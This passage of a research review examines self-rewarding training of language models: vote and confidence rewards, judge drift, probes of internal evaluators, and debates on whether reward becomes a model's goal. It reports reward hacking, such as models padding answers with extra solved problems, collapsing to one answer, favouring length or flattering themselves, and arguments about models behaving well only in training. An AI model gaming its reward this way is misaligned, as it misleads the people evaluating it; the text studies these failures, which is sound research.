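To test this, Wilson and colleagues took the same set of answers and calculated the update twice, once with votes as the reward and once with true answers. They compared the directions of the two updates by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. After they corrected for the limited number of problems, the cosine was 1, within the margin of error, for all five models. In the first training batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, yet the combined update made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

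They also deliberately corrupted true rewards. Reversing 20% of them at random left the direction of the update unchanged. Reversing 20% by a rule that targeted long correct answers and short wrong ones cut the cosine between the corrupted and uncorrupted updates to 0.29. When the rule reversed 30%, the cosine was −0.13, so the corrupted update pointed slightly away from the uncorrupted one.

Training on majority votes can make the votes themselves more accurate. Among 134 hard test problems, the starting model's majority answer was wrong on 66. After 20 steps of training on votes, it was right on 13 of those, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. Training on true answers still helped more. On a test of 500 problems, the accuracy of the model's majority answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with true answers. The errors also accumulated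 from step to step slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

These runs lasted only about 20 steps, too few to show a late collapse, but the same reasoning suggests how one could start. Errors from wrong votes cancel out as long as the wrong answers differ from problem to problem. If the answer 1 begins to win votes on many problems, the errors all push towards the same response, and a bigger batch no longer cancels them out.

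This would fit what happens with small training sets. In runs of 600 steps, He and colleagues saw no collapse with 32 or 128 problems, but sets of 512 or more ended in collapse. With few problems, the model can settle on a separate answer for each one. The votes then become unanimous and the updates stop, perhaps before one answer can spread across problems. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 problems of one contest, the model ended up giving the same answer every time it tried a given problem, for nearly every problem, but accuracy stayed high.

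### Rewarding confidence

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, rewarded self-certainty, the distance of each next-token distribution from a flat one. For a vocabulary of V tokens with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the score at one position is

−(1/V) Σ log(V pⱼ).

With a vocabulary of only four tokens, a flat distribution scores 0. Probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% score 0.43, and probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% score 2.08. An answer's reward is the average over all its positions. The formula does not include the token the model actually wrote, so an unlikely token can still score well if the distribution was sharply peaked.

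A Qwen model with 3 billion weights wrote seven answers to each maths problem, and training reinforced the answers in which it was more confident than average for that problem. Its score on a standard maths test rose from 54.4% to 61.2%. The same training reached 63.6% when it rewarded correct answers, and also when it rewarded answers chosen by a vote among the model's own attempts. On a programming test, which the training problems did not cover, confidence training raised the score from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training on correct maths answers brought no improvement.

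A smaller model, with 1.5 billion weights, went from 9% to 53% on the maths test after confidence training. Before training, it produced repetitive nonsense when given chat-style prompts, so much of the improvement probably came from learning to give a readable answer in the expected format rather than from getting better at maths.

The main maths runs were short, with 58 updates for the smaller models and 117 for the larger ones. He et al. trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on DAPO for longer, comparing five rewards and tuning the settings separately for each. Training on votes matched or beat training on true answers early on, but accuracy later fell while the reward kept rising. Models trained on the other rewards also got worse after early gains, though at different speeds and in different ways.

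| Reward | What earns a high score | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Reaching the most common final answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token distributions far from flat | Slow decline |
| Probability of the whole answer | A high product of token probabilities | Answers became very short |
| Average log-probability | Writing tokens the model found likely | Repetition |
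| Low average entropy | Little uncertainty about each next token | Repetition |

The formulas explain the last three failures. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a probability of about 0.35 and a hundred-token answer about 0.00003, so a reward based on the product favours short answers. Averaging removes this advantage but rewards repetition. Once a model has repeated a phrase a few times, it can predict the next repetition almost perfectly, so each repetition raises the average.

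He and colleagues tried to prevent the decline by changing the settings. Training with 8 votes per problem lasted for the whole pass through the data, but increasing the number to 32 caused collapse within 180 steps. Encouraging exploration by sampling unlikely tokens more often delayed collapse for the three rewards at the bottom of the table. It also kept majority voting stable for longer, though with a lower peak. With self-certainty, it left the model too random to settle on good answers. When they combined the most stabilising settings for majority voting, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

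They conclude that collapse is inevitable and that the settings only affect when it happens. The runs provide strong evidence of this for voting on large problem sets, but they don't establish the general claim. Runs that rewarded self-certainty declined without collapsing. Vote-based rewards stayed more than 80% accurate throughout for a Qwen model that had already learned from worked reasoning examples, but fell to nearly zero accuracy by step 200 for the corresponding base model. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also tended to gain more from training on true answers. What a model has learned beforehand clearly affects how long its votes remain useful, but the most resistant models might or might not have collapsed in a longer run.

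### Frozen and live confidence judges

Zhao and colleagues found that freezing the judge made it less safe, contrary to what the formal models suggest. In one run, the untrained model measured the confidence of each answer throughout training, and in another, the current model did. Around the 100th update, the policy with the frozen judge learned to follow its answer with a second problem that it had already solved, which raised its average score. Its answers became much longer and its accuracy collapsed, while the run with the live judge remained stable.

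Shafayat and colleagues got the opposite result with votes. Before training, they had the model vote on every problem, then used the winning answers as a fixed answer key. Training became more stable, and the model performed about as well as it had with live votes before the collapse.

The two results are compatible because the researchers froze different things. Zhao and colleagues froze a scorer, so the policy could not change it but could still influence its scores by padding answers. Shafayat and colleagues froze the labels, which prevents both kinds of influence. A stored answer may be wrong, but nothing the policy writes can change it or earn credit for a different answer.

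However, stored votes may provide a weaker training signal. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from a frozen base model were nearly as accurate as live votes but produced far less of the update that true answers would have. Shafayat and colleagues' comparison suggests that this weaker signal need not matter much over a long training run, at least for their model.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the live judge's resistance to its changing along with the policy, but they do not explain why this should make the added problem less rewarding. Their runs with a larger model cast doubt on this explanation. Under the original settings, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights solved the given problem and then went on to an unrelated one, much the same behaviour that ruined the run with the frozen judge. The model did this before any training, and training with a live judge strengthened the behaviour.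 The researchers stopped it by simplifying the prompt, lowering the learning rate and sampling more answers per problem.

A live judge also became unsafe when the researchers brought in the judge term by differentiating self-certainty. Accuracy rose briefly and then collapsed.

Longer runs support a weaker version of the original finding. He and colleagues trained with live self-certainty for a full pass through DAPO, about 270 updates. It held up better than the other confidence rewards, but it declined gradually and in several settings brought little improvement. They did not run a frozen self-certainty judge for comparison, so their results show that the live version is fairly durable, but not that it is more durable than a frozen one. These runs may also have been too short to reveal a collapse, since the majority-vote run that collapsed near 1,000 steps had looked stable at 270.

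Wilson and colleagues' measurements give a reason to expect a slow decline. On a Qwen model, the update from live self-certainty had a cosine of 0.90 with the update from true answers, which rose to 0.97 after correcting for answer length. On two Llama models, the cosine was below 0.8 even after the correction. Self-certainty favours a certain kind of answer on every problem, so its errors point in the same direction and do not cancel out the way voting errors do.

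### A guarantee about confidence

Some of the theory is more optimistic. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives mathematical guarantees that repeated self-reward succeeds even from a poor starting point. The reward is the log-probability the current model assigns to a response. In each round, the model writes pairs of responses, and training fits a new model to the differences in their rewards while keeping it close to the current one.

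With a regularisation strength of 1, the ideal update squares each response's probability and then rescales. Three responses with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% would become 47%, 26% and 26% after one round. The leading response would reach 61% after the second round and 83% after the third. This also sharpens the distribution, but more slowly at first than a vote does, because the other responses also receive some reward.

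The guarantee limits how often the final model lacks confidence in its own favourite response. Leaving aside logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which the favourite has a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most about

(1/(γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ₀/(1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)].

Here n is the number of response pairs in each round, and T is the number of rounds. κ₀ (kappa) is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the probability the starting model gives its most likely response. If that probability is always 1%, κ₀ is 100. The constant c is the lowest probability that any model in the process gives its most likely response on any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely response and the second most likely.

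Fu and colleagues interpret the second term in the brackets as the influence of a poor starting model. Because this term shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, they argue that repeated training can overcome a weak start. But their definition of c includes the starting model. If no favourite ever has a probability below c, the average of 1 divided by that probability is at most 1/c, so √κ₀ is at most 1/√c. The second term is therefore never larger than the first, and removing it would at most halve the bound. In the example with favourites at 1%, the second term starts at 10, but the first remains at least 10 however many rounds follow.

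Fu and colleagues make different assumptions from He and colleagues, whose theorem keeps the majority answer fixed and requires steady progress towards it. Fu and colleagues let the majority answer change between rounds, but they require a minimum level of confidence and a clear gap over the runner-up on every prompt in every round. They also assume that the model is flexible enough to represent the ideal update. Under these assumptions, their result covers training on a limited sample, which the sharpening theorem does not.

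Both analyses predict that probability will concentrate on one response. He et al. count this as a failure when the response is wrong, but the guarantee holds whether the response is right or wrong. A model that answered 1 to every problem with near certainty would satisfy it. The proof does not show that confidence tracks quality, so any such link has to come from the starting model.

The mathematical setting also gives every response the same length, so a model cannot gain by writing less, as it can in practice. When Zhao and colleagues used raw log-probability to train a 3-billion-weight model, its answers quickly shrank and its accuracy fell. The guarantee also does not directly apply to systems like that of Yuan and colleagues, whose rewards were written grades, although Fu and colleagues present it as an explanation of why such systems work.

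### The highest reward without a standard

The collapsed model in the DAPO run earned close to the maximum reward by giving the same answer to every question. It cannot have been choosing that answer by comparing possible solutions with a standard of correctness, because that would have led to different answers for different problems. A self-reinforcing tendency is a much better explanation. If the model has a slight tendency to answer 1, that answer occasionally wins a vote, and each win strengthens the tendency, so the answer wins more often.

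This feedback is tighter in one respect than it was for Olds's rats, whose pedal delivered the same current however often they had pressed it before. When a vote decides the reward, an answer is rewarded more reliably the more often the model gives it.

The network does not need to represent the reward for this to happen, because a separate program counts the votes. Confidence rewards require even less of the network, since the program reads probabilities that the network already computes to generate text. A model stuck on a repeated phrase scores well because the next word is easy to predict, and the model can predict it without assessing whether the phrase is any good.

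The early, useful phase is harder to interpret. Votes help only because the model can already solve many of the problems, and solving them may involve some internal check on each step. Zhao and colleagues found that self-certainty separated a model's right answers from its wrong ones more clearly after confidence training than after training on true answers. An internal evaluator could produce that pattern, but so could a model that finds correct reasoning easier to continue and doesn't use its confidence to decide what to write.

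A collapsed model might still be able to recognise a wrong solution. But training on votes would do nothing to preserve that ability, because the model would earn full reward by answering 1 to everything even without it.

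## Whether self-rewarded models judge better and follow their own judgement

Written verdicts require the model to assess an answer, unlike rewards based on votes or confidence. A model that grades thousands of its own answers this way might therefore become a better judge, and might write better as a result. Yuan and colleagues reported both improvements in 2024, and later work helps show how much of each came from the model's own grades.

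### Three rounds of self-grading

Yuan and colleagues trained their first model only on human-written answers and grading examples, and each later model on its predecessor's grades. They discarded pairs with tied grades, which left 3,964 pairs of answers to train the second model and 6,942 to train the third. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in a pair more probable relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model.

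The researchers measured the quality of the answers by having GPT-4 compare them with answers from GPT-4 Turbo. They measured the judging by checking how often the model ranked two human-written answers in the same order as human raters had.

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Judge's agreement with human rankings | Answer length (first model = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1.0 |
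| Second | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1.4 |
| Third | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2.3 |

The win rate doubled, but the judging improved by only three percentage points over two rounds. The human grading examples had a much larger effect. A model trained on the human-written answers alone agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time, and adding the grading examples raised that by 13.6 points.

The last of these gains in judging is also too small to rely on. If each of the 541 test examples was one answer to be graded, the test contained roughly 500 pairs, and the third model's lead of 1.3 points over the second is six or seven pairs. The third model did no better than the second on two stricter measures. Both models ranked all the answers to a prompt in the same order as the human raters 14.3% of the time, and the answers the third model gave full marks were slightly less likely to be the raters' favourites.

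Still, the judge did not get worse, contrary to what one would expect from the wireheading comparison. Yuan and colleagues suggest that grading is itself an instruction to follow, so a model that gets better at following instructions also gets better at grading. If so, training on pairs labelled by another competent judge might have improved the grading just as much as self-reward did.

A before-and-after comparison cannot show whether self-judging caused an improvement, because each round also brought more training and longer answers. One control would be to use a frozen copy of the first model to label the answer pairs in every round. If the answers improved as much in that run, updating the judge contributed nothing. A second control would use an outside judge's labels to test whether the model's grading improves without self-grading.

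Measuring a judge by its agreement with rankings cannot detect leniency, because adding a point to every grade leaves the rankings unchanged. The test answers were also written by people, while in training the judge graded the model's own answers, which were getting longer. A judge could get better at grading human-written answers and still miss the errors that training made common in the model's answers.

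The loop was also not entirely closed, because the researchers used Claude 2's preferences to decide when to stop. Every 200 steps, Claude 2 compared the model's answers with those from the previous checkpoint. The researchers therefore didn't have to choose checkpoints by the model's scores of its own answers, which would have favoured lenient judges.

### How much of the gain was length

GPT-4 tends to prefer longer answers, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed to their results. They also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and their ratings agreed with GPT-4's. But they weren't independent raters, and people may prefer longer answers too.

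*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) repeats the method with smaller models and reports win rates with and without a correction for answer length. Over three rounds, the uncorrected win rate of Mistral-7B-Instruct rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, much like the rise in the original experiment, while the average length of its answers grew from 1,549 to 2,871. The corrected win rate rose from 23.5% to 26.7% after one round, then fell back to 24.0%. A weaker Mistral model that the researchers fine-tuned themselves also gained about two points in the first round and lost them by the third.

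The uncorrected win rate can evidently rise by 12 points while the corrected one barely changes, so the doubled win rate in the original experiment is weak evidence of better answers. This doesn't prove that the original gains came from length, because Yuan and colleagues' model had ten times as many weights and its judge was probably much better.

Zhou and colleagues also trained the weaker model with a fixed outside judge, a reward model called Skywork. The trained model's corrected win rate rose from 10.2% to 15.9%, while the self-graded version's rose from 10.65% to 10.74%. Skywork had learned from a large amount of preference data, so the comparison is stronger evidence that a good judge helps than that keeping the judge fixed does.

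### Training the judge

If judging improves only as a by-product of better writing, one remedy is to train it directly. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) tested this with a model that criticises its own work as it solves maths problems. Before reinforcement learning, the model rejected only 4% of its answers, although 29% were wrong. When training rewarded only correct answers and the right format, it caught about 21% of its wrong answers. Adding a reward for accurate critiques improved error detection substantially, and the model then rejected 21% of all its answers.

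That reward requires knowing which answers are right. Using the critiques themselves as an extra reward for each reasoning step brought no reliable improvement. Better critiques therefore do not necessarily provide a better training signal, at least in the form tested.

Meta-Rewarding, a successor to self-rewarding language models, trains the model's judging without an answer key. As Zhou and colleagues describe it, the same model takes on a third role as a "meta-judge" that evaluates its own verdicts. In Africa and Ting's set-up, training reinforced the highest grades. A meta-judge can instead prefer a well-argued grade of 4 to a careless 10, so training on its preferences doesn't directly push grades upwards. However, the meta-judge has the same weights as the judge, so a model that tends to overlook arithmetic errors in a tidy solution may also approve a verdict that overlooks them.

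*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) avoids this circle by labelling the judge's training pairs according to how the answers were produced, regardless of how the judge scores them. In this system, a Challenger writes difficult tasks, a Solver answers them, and a Judge scores the answers. The Solver's reward is the Judge's score, and the Challenger gets a higher reward when the Solver scores badly.

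The Judge learns from two kinds of pairs of answers. In the first, the Solver and the Challenger both answer a task, and the Solver's answer is labelled as better because only the Solver has practised answering. In the second, the Challenger breaks a task into easier parts, the Solver completes each part, and the Challenger combines the results. The combined answer is labelled as better than one the Solver wrote in a single attempt. For a week's family holiday in Paris, the parts were transport, hotels, activities, restaurants and the layout of the itinerary.

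The Judge gives each answer a number, J. Its implied probability that answer A is better than answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(J(A) − J(B))).

A lead of 1 gives a probability of 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training raises this probability for the answer labelled as better.

Chu and colleagues compared this system with a version whose judge stayed frozen, a control that the original self-rewarding experiment lacked. The two versions improved together for about three rounds. Then the version with the frozen judge levelled off, while the one with the live judge kept improving through all ten rounds.

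| Version | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| Frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| Live judge | 54.4 | 20.8 |

Updating the judge helped, especially on open-ended tasks, but training with a frozen judge produced more than half of the improvement on both kinds of task. Chu and colleagues argue that the Solver eventually improves to the point where a frozen judge can no longer tell the Solver's better answers from its worse ones.

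The labels were less reliable than the reasoning behind them suggests. When Claude Opus 4.8 compared the answers in each pair in the first round, it preferred the Solver's answer over the Challenger's in 88% of pairs, but the combined answer over the single attempt in only 21%. Since training used equal numbers of both kinds of pair, only about 55% of the labels in that round matched Claude's preferences. Claude did not prefer the combined answers in a majority of pairs until the fourth round, and later preferred them in 70% to 80%. Meanwhile, the rate at which it preferred the Solver's answers over the Challenger's fell to about 66%, as the tasks became too hard for both.

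These labels may also teach the Judge to favour padding if the Solver develops a habit of it, because the Solver's answer is by definition labelled better than the Challenger's. The second kind of pair offers some protection, because there the Solver's ordinary answer is labelled worse. This may partly explain why removing either kind of pair lowered the final scores.

The Judge's average accuracy on an independent test of reward models rose from 92.6% to 93.9%. Most of the improvement came on pairs in which the better answer is written more plainly than the worse one, where accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9%. This is encouraging because the self-judged maths experiments failed when the judge accepted neat but incorrect solutions.

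However, *J-Zero* is only indirect evidence about self-reward, because its judge is a separate reward model with its own weights. Chu and colleagues leave testing a single model in all three roles to future work. They also stopped each run when its average score on outside benchmarks began to fall, which a system relying entirely on its own scores could not do.

### What anchors a judge in a large system

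Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory, used self-judging to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), rewards came from programs and tests where possible. For tasks such as creative writing and open-ended questions, the model judged its own work by writing several responses and comparing them in pairs against written criteria.

Three outside signals constrained the judge. Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot trained the model to judge on public and in-house preference datasets. People also wrote the judging criteria, some of them for particular kinds of request. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept updating the judge on the model's own attempts at tasks with checkable results, so that it would keep learning what success looked like as the model changed.

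The last of these is the most direct protection against a drifting judge. It depends on skill at judging maths or code carrying over to essays and advice, where no program can check the verdict. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* argues that this skill does carry over. The finished model ranked fifth overall in July 2025 on a public leaderboard based on blind user votes, so people other than the model's own judge liked its answers. But that ranking reflects all of K2's training, so it can't show how much the self-judging contributed or whether the judge stayed accurate.

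Two of the criteria address reward hacking. A response may not open by complimenting the user or the question, and it may not explain why it is a good response. The second rule would have penalised the policy that Liu and colleagues trained, which added a note praising its own refusal. However, the criteria also discourage phrases such as "I might be wrong". Moonshot acknowledges that the judge may therefore favour confident answers when the matter is uncertain, and that the model may sometimes overstate its certainty. A rule meant to prevent one kind of reward hacking could therefore encourage the model to gain reward by sounding too confident.

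*AudioRSI* (2026), a method for training models to reason about sound, anchors the reward instead of the judge. A copy of the policy compares each line of reasoning with the others written for the same question, and the average result becomes a self-critique score. The full reward is

outcome reward + α × self-critique score,

where α sets the weight of the model's own opinion. Suppose a correct answer earns an outcome reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the self-critique score lies between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, a wrong answer that wins every comparison gets 0.5 and a correct answer that loses every comparison gets 1. With α at 2, the wrong answer would get 2 and come out ahead. As long as α is below 1, the self-critique can only choose among answers that the outcome reward treats as equal. This makes a corrupted judge much less dangerous, but the method needs an answer key.

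All these anchors let developers notice if the model and its judge go wrong together. Yang and colleagues warn that policies and evaluators may adapt to each other while performance by independent standards stalls or declines. They recommend measuring the feedback's accuracy separately from the policy's ability, since one can improve without the other.

### Two preferences in one network

So far, "the judge" has meant the verdicts a model writes when asked. A model trained with DPO also has a second set of preferences, which researchers can calculate from its output probabilities.

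The calculation reverses the sharpening formula, which turns a reference model's probabilities and a reward into the best policy. Someone who knows the probabilities before and after training can therefore work backwards to the reward:

implicit reward = β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the reference model),

plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. If β is 0.1 and training has tripled the probability of answer A and doubled that of answer B, their implicit rewards are about 0.11 and 0.07. The model implicitly prefers A, even if B is still the likelier answer.

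Zhou and colleagues compared these implicit preferences with the written verdicts of their self-rewarded Mistral model. On new pairs of answers, the two disagreed 49.5% of the time in the first round, 50.3% in the second and 52.5% in the third, about as often as expected by chance. The answers that training had made the model more likely to write were, in effect, unrelated to the ones it judged better.

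The disagreement was almost as high, at 48% to 50%, on pairs the model had already trained on, which is more surprising because DPO fits the implicit reward to the labels on those pairs. Zhou and colleagues point out that the implicit reward on those pairs mostly reproduces the previous judge's labels, so the disagreement is mainly between the old judge and the new one. The new judge apparently reversed around half of the old judge's labels.

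The simpler explanation for these reversals is that neither judge could tell which answer was better, though the new judge might have made them because it had improved. On a standard test of judging, this model's written verdicts were right only about half the time, no better than guessing. Such weak judging also limits how far the result applies. Zhou and colleagues tested only models with 7 billion weights, and a 70-billion-weight model that agrees with human rankings four times out of five might be far more consistent.

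They then trained the two preferences to agree. For each pair of answers, the model used each preference to compute the probability that the first was better. Training moved each probability towards the other, but only when the target probability was above 70%. It also rewarded confidence, because otherwise both probabilities could settle at 50% and agree without favouring either answer. DPO used only the pairs on which the two preferences matched.

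Over three rounds, the corrected win rate of the weaker Mistral model rose from 10.8% to 24.9%, compared with 15.9% with the outside judge. Mistral-7B-Instruct rose from 22.1% to 35.0%. Without the agreement training in the last round, the weaker model reached 22.7% instead of 24.9%, and without the selection of matching pairs, it reached 22.4%. The method also used several judging prompts and a penalty on length, so agreement was not the only cause of the improvement.

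Unlike Yuan and colleagues' method, this one changes the judge directly, because training differentiates the probability of each written verdict. It pushes verdicts towards agreement rather than high grades. Two preferences in the same network could still agree on the same mistake. In these runs, though, matching preferences were more accurate on the outside test than either kind alone. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, their accuracy rose from round to round with agreement training and gradually fell without it.

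None of this shows that the model has a single evaluator behind both preferences, because training could instead have produced two separate mechanisms that give matching results. The implicit reward is also weak evidence of any evaluator, since researchers can calculate it for any model, given a reference model to compare it with. For example, the collapsed model that answered 1 to every maths problem also has an implicit reward, which is presumably highest for answering 1.

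### Reading expected success from hidden states

Better evidence would come from a language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer. Researchers can train a small separate network, called a probe, to predict something from a hidden state, such as whether the model will answer correctly. If the probe succeeds, the hidden state contains that information, but the model might not use it.

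Several studies have decoded correctness or confidence in this way. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) also examines where the information is and what happens when it is removed. Its main models are versions of Qwen 2.5 trained on maths with rewards for correct answers.

The probe read the hidden state and estimated the model's chance of success. During training, its estimate at each token had to match its estimate at the next one, and the final estimate had to match the actual result. Xu and colleagues then discarded the positions in the hidden state that the probe relied on least. With fewer than 1% left, the probe still predicted success about as well as before. They call the remaining positions "value neurons".

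Their main test of the probe took place before the model had written a single word of its answer. They measured accuracy by taking one problem the model went on to solve and one it failed, and asking how often the probe gave the solved one the higher score. Guessing would be right half the time. Averaged over four smaller models and two benchmarks, the results were:

| Source of the prediction | Ranked the solved problem higher |
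|---|---|
| Value neurons | 67% |
| Length of the question | 62% |
| Probe on the full hidden state | 60% |
| Confidence the model stated in words | 52% |
| Probability of the next token | 48% |

The value neurons did best by a small margin. Question length alone came close, and for the smallest model it did better on both benchmarks. So before the answer begins, the probe may partly be detecting signs of a hard question. At the end of the answer, the probe's accuracy mostly stayed above 80%, which question length is less likely to explain.

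The stated confidence matters more for self-reward. On average, the models' stated estimates of their chances were barely better than guessing, even though their hidden states contained more accurate information. Llama was an exception on maths, where its stated confidence did as well as its value neurons. A method that trains on written verdicts may therefore be using a worse signal than one the network already has. The maths experiment that made a judge answer first also suggests this, since that judge could do much better than its ordinary verdicts indicated.

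Xu and colleagues also looked for activity in the network that tracks progress through a solution. They stopped the model after each paragraph, had it finish the solution many times from that point, and counted how often it succeeded. If the success rate rises from 30% before a paragraph to 80% after it, the paragraph was worth about 0.5. They then trained a second probe to predict these changes from another small set of positions, which they call "dopamine neurons" after the brain cells that respond to unexpected rewards. In one failed solution, the activity of one such neuron dropped sharply where the reasoning went wrong.

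### Removing the signal and using it

Decoding shows that information is present in a model, and changing that information can show whether it affects the model's output. Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons in one layer to zero and had the model solve maths problems. They did this separately for four layers and compared the results with those from zeroing the same number of other neurons.

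| Neurons set to zero | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| Random neurons | 74.6% |
| Neurons most useful for predicting the next token | 76.4% |
| Neurons with the largest weights | 71.6% |
| Neurons that a standard pruning method ranks highest | 65.8% |

In one layer, accuracy fell to 1.2%. Zeroing value neurons in the second layer cut accuracy by 40 percentage points on grade-school maths and 16 on science questions, but changed scores on two tests of factual recall by less than 4 points, raising one and lowering the other.

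This satisfies part of the definition of an internal evaluator. The neurons carry information about how well the model is likely to do, and removing them changes what it produces. But it is unclear whether the output changes because that information is lost. Neurons that represent features of the problem, such as how many quantities it involves, would help a probe predict success and would also be needed to solve the problem. Zeroing them would ruin the solution even if the model never assessed its own work. Xu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary for related reasons. A probe trained on other answers might select different neurons, and some neurons may have been selected only because their activity is unusually large.

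Another of their experiments suggests that the model does not fully use the information in its hidden states. At the end of each paragraph, the model wrote four possible continuations, and the researchers kept one. Average accuracy across three models was 66.1% when they chose at random and 72.3% when they chose the continuation that the dopamine neurons scored highest. The gain would probably have been smaller if the model already relied on this signal to pick its next step.

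The model's own estimate that a continuation was correct, the score closest to a written verdict, gave only 67.3%. The implicit reward, calculated from the model's probabilities before and after reinforcement learning, gave 63.5%, slightly worse than choosing at random. All of these scores come from the same network but differ in how well they identify a good step. This makes it harder to speak of the model's judgement of its answer, because the result depends on which score is used.

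None of this was done on a self-rewarded model. Xu and colleagues' main models learned from checkable maths answers, and the researchers describe none of their other models as having learned from their own verdicts, confidence or votes. Zhou and colleagues studied self-rewarded models, but examined only their outputs. Self-reward might leave the value neurons unchanged, make them more accurate, or make them track whatever earns a high grade.

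A more direct test would train one copy of a model on its own grades and another on an answer key. Researchers could then find the value neurons in each copy and, instead of zeroing them, use them to raise the model's estimate of success partway through a flawed solution. If the neurons belong to an evaluator that guides the writing, the model should be less likely to correct the error and should grade the finished solution more generously. If only the grade changed, the evaluator would affect how the model grades solutions but not how it writes them.

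## What self-reward implies about the goals a model forms

Suppose researchers raised a self-rewarded model's estimate of its own success, and the model then stopped correcting its mistakes. Some people would conclude that the researchers had found the model's goal, while others would say they had only learned more about how it behaves. In 2024 the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope named these positions goal realism, the view that goals are distinct structures inside a system, and goal reductionism, the view that talk of goals only summarises patterns of behaviour.

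Belrose and Pope defended reductionism against the argument that training will probably produce an AI with a reason to behave well in training and differently afterwards. The argument rests on the claim that a capable AI could have any of a huge number of goals, most of which would give it such a reason. Belrose and Pope objected that this treats a goal as a separate part that training selects and installs. If a network has only a large set of learned responses, some of which together look like the pursuit of something, the number of possible goals is little evidence of what training will produce.

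One reply is to count the whole networks, rather than the goals, that fit the training data. This avoids assuming that a model has a single slot for its goal, but it requires explaining which networks training tends to find. A realist about goals can also drop that assumption. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes motivations as high-level features between a model's inputs and the features that select its words. A model could have several of these at once, spread over many neurons, and researchers could still look for them.

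For a realist, however good a self-rewarded summariser's summaries are, it has the goal of writing good summaries only if something like an internal evaluator drives its writing. For a reductionist, it has the goal if saying so predicts its behaviour better than a list of its habits would. For example, the goal would predict that the model will fix a false sentence someone inserts into its draft, even if it has never seen that kind of error. This requirement excludes trivial goals. Saying that the collapsed maths model has the goal of answering 1, for instance, only repeats what it does.

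Realists and reductionists rarely disagree about what evidence to collect. A reductionist can take into account how a model behaves after researchers alter its hidden states, because that is still behaviour. They differ more over what to expect in new situations. A realist who has found an evaluator will expect it to govern the model there, while a reductionist will want to see how the model behaves first.

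### Reward as a cause and reward as a target

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward shapes an agent's habits of thought without becoming what the agent wants. In its main example, a person trains an agent by pressing a button whenever the agent puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations behind that action, such as "if there is trash in front of me, pick it up". Because the agent was thinking about the trash, not the button, training had no button-seeking thoughts to strengthen.

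Later the agent learns that the button exists and considers pressing it. It can predict that pressing the button would strengthen its tendency to press it, and it would then spend its time on the button instead of the trash. An agent that cares about clearing trash has no reason to want this. Turner thinks the same reasoning explains why most people don't take up an addictive drug just because they know it would be rewarding.

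Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Turner argues that training need not produce such agents just because it selects for high reward, since evolution selected for spreading genes and did not produce animals that care about spreading genes. Training also selects equally for pursuing anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent always gets its reward at the only red object in a maze, for example, training favours seeking red as strongly as seeking reward.

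The argument allows exceptions. If someone eats pizza while thinking "this is going to be so rewarding," the experience reinforces that thought too, and they may come to care more about reward. Turner expected advanced agents to value reward somewhat, but not as their main motive.

Critics replied that a training algorithm that does no planning can still produce a network that pursues reward. Suppose a network chooses between two levers, only one of which gives a reward, and the experimenters occasionally swap them. A network with no memory learns to pull the rewarded lever and keeps pulling the same one after a swap, until further training changes its weights. A network that remembers its past rewards may learn to switch levers after a few failures, even with its weights frozen. The same algorithm can train both, but only the second network follows the reward. In 2023 Turner added a note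 limiting the original argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy without building a model of the world. The lever example still applies, because these methods can train both networks.

A related problem is that varied training could strengthen the thought "what will score well here?" If a model trains on mazes and sonnets, each task strengthens its own habits, but both could strengthen this thought. Turner accepted in his essay that a broad curriculum might have this effect, but pointed out that it also strengthens the ability to do the tasks.

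Turner has since withdrawn one argument, which was that an agent would learn to care about things like trash long before it knew what reward was, so thoughts about reward would come too late to dominate. Language models are trained on text about reward, and about AIs that pursue it, before reinforcement learning starts. Such text can also affect their behavior. Hu, Wright and colleagues report in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that documents which discuss reward hacking without demonstrating it can increase or decrease a model's reward hacking. Turner now considers the direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022.

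The main claim remains, with a distinction between two behaviours that are both called "reward hacking". Specification gaming means finding an unintended way to score well, such as writing a program that contains the expected test results. Reward optimisation means trying to raise the reward for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the reward function. EURISKO's ships with 101 crew were specification gaming. Turner also regards nearly all the reward hacking seen in language models as specification gaming, and therefore not as evidence against the 2022 essay.

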